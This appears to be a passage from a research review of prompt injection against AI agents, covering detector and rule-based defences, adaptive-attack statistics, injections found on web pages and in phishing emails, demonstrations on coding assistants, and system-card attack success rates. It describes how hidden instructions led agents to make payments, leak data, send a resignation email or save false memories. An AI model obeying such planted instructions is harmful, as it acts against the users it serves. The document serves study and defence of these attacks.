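The WARD-2B detector's results depend heavily on the fixed set of attacks used to test it. It stopped every attack that used pop-ups from VPI-Bench, which state the attacker's task openly, but almost none that used pop-ups from AdaptiveVPI. Retraining it on AdaptiveVPI's pages cut the compromise rate to 0%, but it then raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for computer use and 76.7% for browser use. The 0% rate was also measured on fixed pages, with no new adaptive search against the retrained detector.

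All these attacks targeted agents running Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers took the pages that had compromised these agents in at least two of three runs and tried them, unchanged, on two other open models. Gemma-4-12B was compromised in 92.2% of computer-use runs and 84.1% of browser-use runs, and Muse-Glimmer-30B in 83.9% of computer-use runs and 94.7% of browser-use runs. Choosing pages that had already worked at least twice makes transfer more likely, and a request to sign in again should work on many models because agents often have to grant it. None of the three models is a leading commercial one.

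### How realistic the attacker is

Defenders can argue that these tests give the attacker unrealistic advantages. The search by Nasr and colleagues uses feedback on what the agent did after every attempt and, when the defence is a detector, its confidence score. Someone who emails a company's assistant may get no feedback. The attacker in the tests also knows the user's task and optimises a separate injection for each one, and an attack counts as successful if any of hundreds of attempts works. An ASR of 95% therefore means that the attacker eventually succeeded in 95% of scenarios, not that the next malicious email has a 95% chance of succeeding.

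The number of queries needed is a weaker objection. Half the successful searches on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries or fewer, and no defence in the study raised the median above 110. An attacker can often practise on a private copy of the product, although the vendor may notice an account that keeps testing injections. MELON's figures show that keeping a defence secret helps somewhat, but attackers who knew nothing about it still had a 76% success rate.

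Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed, but by less than if each attempt were independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks: an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. Some scenarios evidently take many more attempts than others, so an attacker who can choose the scenario will pick an easy one.

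Products also have several layers of defence. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external protections for their main tests. With those protections on, a different version of their attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. The tasks, attacker and budget all differed from the main tests, so the low success rate cannot be attributed to the protections alone.

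### Defences that limit what the agent may do

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences because their attack was bound to fail against it in most of the chosen scenarios. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the best-known example. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a planning model writes a program that fixes the sequence of tool calls. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted emails and web pages, and nothing it reads can change that sequence. An injected order to forward invoices has no effect if the program has no forwarding step.

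Having to plan before reading makes an agent less flexible, as Chen and colleagues also point out. It cannot follow the steps in a file it has yet to open. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection within its threat model succeeded. That threat model excludes harm done purely through text, such as a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary. Systems with several agents have another weakness. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, an injection stored in a database reaches an email agent through another agent, and the email agent's planner reads it directly.

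Progent takes a less drastic approach and checks each tool call against a list of rules, which a language model writes and can update during the task. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. The attack success rate was 25.8% without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. They then wrote an injection that presented the attacker's action as harmless and already authorised, hoping that the rule-writing model would allow it. The success rate of this attack against Progent was 2.6%.

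This is weak evidence that Progent withstands an adaptive attacker. The attack used knowledge of the defence, but it was a single hand-written template that did not change in response to failures. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the template's milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. One of the three settings had no successful attacks even without a defence, which lowers all the averages. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle, though they state most of these limits themselves.

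Rules about tools cannot catch an attack that misuses a permitted tool. Wang and colleagues tested this with AgentPI, a set of tasks in which the agent has to rely on what it reads. When the injection called for an unauthorised tool, Progent stopped nearly all attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent completed fewer than 30% of its ordinary tasks. Progent gave little protection when the injection changed an account number or falsified a fact on which the next step depended, because the agent was still using permitted tools, such as the payment tool with the wrong recipient.

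Broad tools may cause a similar problem. *INFUSE* (2026) tested controls modelled on CaMeL and Progent for agents that run shell commands, using five models and 200 cases for each combination. In nine of ten comparisons, the attack success rate was indistinguishable from that of the undefended agent. The result applies only to these adaptations, not to the original systems. One likely reason is that a shell command can do almost anything, so a rule that leaves the agent useful also allows many attacks.

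Fixed rules work better when the developer can state exactly what must not happen. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from a model's prompt. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in application code that checked each reply before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The developer knew the secrets in advance and could look for them, which is not possible with an account number that the agent has yet to read.

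## Prompt injection reported in deployed products

Evidence about prompt injection in deployed products is patchier than evidence from laboratory tests, where researchers choose the model, the task and the number of attempts, and can see whether the attack worked. Security companies report injections they find on web pages and in emails, which shows what attackers try. But they rarely learn whether an agent followed the injected instructions, because someone else holds its logs. Researchers who attack a product can show that an attack works on one version in one set-up, but not how often it would work elsewhere. Vendors can run thousands of attacks on their own models, but they also choose the attacks, and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests.

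### Injections found on web pages

In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a web archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. Google used software to find familiar prompt injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, then used Gemini to assess whether each phrase was out of place on its page. People checked the results.

Most of the injections were pranks, advice on how to summarise the page, or attempts to promote a business in AI answers or keep AI systems away. One site sent AI systems to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and some told the agent to delete the user's files, but Google found these attacks crude and saw little sign of the stronger methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google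 doesn't say how many there were.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an advertising scam and 12 other cases. The scam page sold "military glasses" and contained 24 injections designed to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Injections on other pages were meant to make agents buy running shoes, send $5,000 through PayPal or praise a spa. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed AI ad reviewer.

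The most common aim in Unit 42's data was to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 grades severity by what would happen if the agent obeyed, so a single line telling an agent to delete its database counts as critical, even if no agent with database access reads the page or would follow the order.

### A payment scam, a phishing email and tools for sale

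Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported in the press in early July 2026, documents two campaigns. In one, a website posed as the documentation for a Python library. Hidden text instructed AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, with a card or about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. The visible page asked human developers for the same payment. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website. The other campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to rank the fake site first.

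Zscaler then tested 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. For the payment scam, it gave an agent a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit. Four models paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Llama 3. Zscaler does not report how often it ran each model, so some of the other 22 might have paid on another run. A spending limit might not have helped much, because the sums were small. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, a Zscaler research director said the attacker may have chosen them to stay within agents' usual limits.

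In the DeBank test, no model trusted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

Zscaler found no agent outside its sandbox that had paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, perhaps from earlier scams. This is some evidence that the scam had earned little, though the wallet's records would not show card payments.

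The evidence for phishing emails is thinner. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda reported in research published on 7 October. The email looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader. A hidden instruction could make an AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox. The attack doesn't need an agent with access to money or files, because the reader takes the harmful action.

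Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case of an assistant following the instructions. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described malicious prompts in emails in July of the previous year.

Criminals can also buy tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, covered in the trade press by August 2026, found sellers on closed forums offering programs that generate injections in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Calendar invitations are useful to attackers because some programs add them to the calendar before the recipient accepts, so an assistant may read them without any action by the user.

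Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and says it has not seen the email technique used regularly or at scale. It doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the sample PDFs. The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but Proofpoint doesn't say how many buyers or victims there are. It suspects that most criminals have had little reason to change their methods, because deceiving people still works well.

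### Demonstrations on coding assistants and chatbots

Researchers have shown injections working on many more products than criminals are known to have compromised. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists the work of Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who published one report a day in August 2025. By mid-August, he had covered ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules, among others. The list is good evidence that the whole class of products shares a weakness, though it gives no success rates.

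Two demonstrations from July 2026 used image files. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) reported on 11 July that a harmless-looking picture could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes the other, InkJect, from the security company DeepKeep. The attacker puts a picture containing instructions in a public code repository, and the model reads it while working on the user's request. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use.

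DeepKeep tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that all four obeyed both versions of the attack, although they would have refused the same instructions if given as ordinary text. In the simulated OpenClaw tests, adding an image also made an attack on GPT-5.5 succeed after text alone had failed.

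Davison writes that success rates varied between the models, but neither article gives the rates or the number of attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models by then, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. DeepKeep told both companies about the problem before publishing, but neither article reports a response or a fix. DeepKeep's technology chief said the result showed a need for "purpose-built security", a type of product sold by companies like DeepKeep.

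Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes how an image generated by ChatGPT made Claude Opus 4.7 save false memories, which could affect the user's later chats. The post says that Claude models from Opus 4.6 onwards are much harder to attack because they reason before acting, and that most well-known attacks fail against them. One way around this was to set the model a puzzle.

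### OpenAI's account of hardening Atlas

A vendor can look for such attacks before outsiders do and change the product when it finds one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes this process for Atlas, a browser whose agent can click and type on the user's behalf.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, as it later did with GPT-Red. The attacker could test and revise its draft attacks in a simulator, which returned a full record of the Atlas agent's reasoning and actions. Outsiders do not get the reasoning.

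In the published example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that its attacker could also direct tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports.

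OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on these attacks, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. But it published no success rate from before or after the update, so it is unclear how much of the weakness remains. It advises users to stay logged out of websites when a task allows it, to check confirmation requests and to give narrow instructions. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and Google's security team takes a similar view in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026).

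### Injection figures in system cards

System cards, the safety reports that vendors publish with new models, give attack success rates, but these mean little without the number of attempts. The table lists 2026 figures for indirect injection. Gray Swan is a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents and turns the attacks into benchmarks.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate (%) |
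|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | 1 | 3.77 |
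| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 1 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5 |

Opus 4.6's vulnerability to prompt injection depended heavily on the setting, according to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 card. No attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but on a graphical interface, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded more than half the time, even with safeguards.

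Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, zero failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers do not choose scenarios at random, and the result also depends on how many attempts they had at each scenario.

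The autumn figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026). Astra's failure rate was about 18 times lower than Sol's on the automated attacks, but the improvement was smaller on Gray Swan's 1,810 curated attacks. On the curated set, the failure rates over 15 attempts were 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If attempts were independent, these would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% for a single attempt, a 3.5-fold drop. OpenAI trained Astra with its GPT-Red method, so exposure to that attacker may explain part of the larger gain on the automated attacks.

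The Gray Swan attacks come from competitions held in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, and nobody adapted them to Astra. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, and the card does not make clear whether Sol had the same protection. The Gray Swan rows for Claude may use a different selection of attacks, so they do not establish that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who describe one of the competitions, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

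Another test in the Astra card amounts to indirect injection, though OpenAI lists it under communication between agents. An agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% rate does not estimate how often Sol would fail in normal use.

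The choice of attacker can reverse the ranking of models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's indirect attacks had average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, so Luna resisted them best. But the small attacker that Yin and colleagues trained succeeded far more often against Luna than against Terra.

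### Which methods appear outside the laboratory

Nearly all the injections that security companies describe are plain written instructions. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the techniques in its data as social engineering, such as false claims of authority or requests disguised as compliance checks. Another 1.8% were "garbled text", the category most like gradient-optimized strings, but Unit 42 defines it as unusual punctuation and broken phrasing, which a person can easily write. None of these reports documents a string or image that an attacker optimized by gradient search.

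Attackers may gain little from gradient search, because optimized strings transferred poorly to the closed models behind many products, and a good hand-written template sometimes worked just as well.

Rewriting by a language model is harder to rule out, because a fluent rewrite looks like any other text. SC Media notes that the payment code on the fake documentation site reported by Zscaler had the heavy commenting typical of AI-generated code, and Google found a promotional injection apparently written by an automated marketing tool. A model may have helped to write both. Neither report shows that anyone refined the text by testing it on a target model, as PAIR and TAP do. A published page contains only the final version, so evidence of refinement would be in the attacker's own records.

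Security companies could also miss an optimized attack. Google's scan began with known phrases, so it would miss an injection that contained none of them. It examined the code and text of pages but not image pixels, and it excluded most social media. An attacker with an expensive injection also has good reason to send it to one company instead of posting it on a public website. The victim might never connect a leaked file or a $3 charge with something an agent had read.

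Other features of these reports tend to overstate the threat. The companies sell protection, and they count attempts, most of which may never reach an agent that could carry them out. A careless scan also picks up articles about prompt injection, which made up most of Google's early detections. Unit 42's article contains a notice telling AI agents not to follow its examples. Different companies may also count the same attacker. For example, the running-shoe site in Unit 42's March report appears on Zscaler's list of sites linked to the payment scam.

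Secondhand accounts can report attempted fraud as actual losses. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says the campaigns Zscaler reported caused unauthorized payments and financial losses. Zscaler saw payments only from its own agents, which had no real money to spend.
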